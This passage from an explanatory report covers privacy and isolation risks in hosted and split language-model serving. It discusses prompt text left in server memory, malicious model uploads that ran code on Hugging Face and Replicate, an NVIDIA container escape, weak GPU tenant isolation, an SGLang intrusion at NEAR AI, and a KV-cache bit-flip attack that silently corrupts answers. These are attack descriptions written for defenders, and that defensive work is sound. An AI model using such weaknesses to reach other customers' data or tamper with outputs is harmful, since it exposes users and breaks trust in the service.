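Splitting helps more with text left in a server's main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) planted marker strings in prompts sent to a consumer language-model program. All sixteen markers were still in the computer's main memory after three requests, even though a graphics card did part of the work. A split model's server would hold features instead of text, so an intruder would have to invert them to recover the text.

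### Platforms that run customers' code

Some platforms let customers upload their own models or layers, which amounts to letting them run programs. In 2024, researchers at Wiz ran code on Hugging Face's servers by uploading a specially made model file. A malicious customer could have used the same weakness to reach other customers' models. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a similar problem at Replicate, another hosting company. According to The Hacker News (2024), an attacker there could also have intercepted prompts, but Replicate fixed the flaw and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

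Hosting companies often separate customers with containers, which give each program its own view of the machine but share the operating system. In 2025, Wiz showed that a malicious container could escape and take over the whole machine through a flaw in NVIDIA's container software. SecurityWeek reports that the attack needed a three-line setup file and could have exposed the data and models of everyone on the same hardware. Dataconomy's *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (2025) notes that Wiz had found another escape in the same software a year earlier.

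Weak separation was still a problem in 2026. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a critical review of companies that rent out graphics cards. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) discusses one case from that review, in which a provider gave each customer separate management software but ran their programs on shared machines. vCluster made that software and sells stronger isolation, so it has an interest in the argument. It says the provider ignored its instructions.

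An actual break-in followed in November. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's servers. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in a confidential mode meant to prevent this.

Sharing a GPU with strangers' programs brings further risks. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) considers an attacker who flips a single bit in another program's KV cache, so that customers get wrong answers with no visible fault. The attack requires certain NVIDIA GPUs without hardware partitions and with error correction turned off, which is how some cloud companies rent them out. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a way to break the isolation between users of one GPU through the feature that moves data between the GPU's memory and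 the computer's.

The safest arrangement gives each customer who uploads code a separate machine and graphics card. The provider then can't fill one customer's idle time with another's requests, and it loses the nearly free capacity that batching provides. A cheaper option is for the provider to write the code for the layers itself and accept only weights from customers, in a file format that can't contain code.

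Splitting the model is another way to avoid running customers' code on the provider's server, because customers can keep their custom layers on their own devices. In a U-shaped service, they can change both the first and the last layers this way. But the server still has to read the tensors they send, and a flaw like the one in vLLM could let a customer run code on it.
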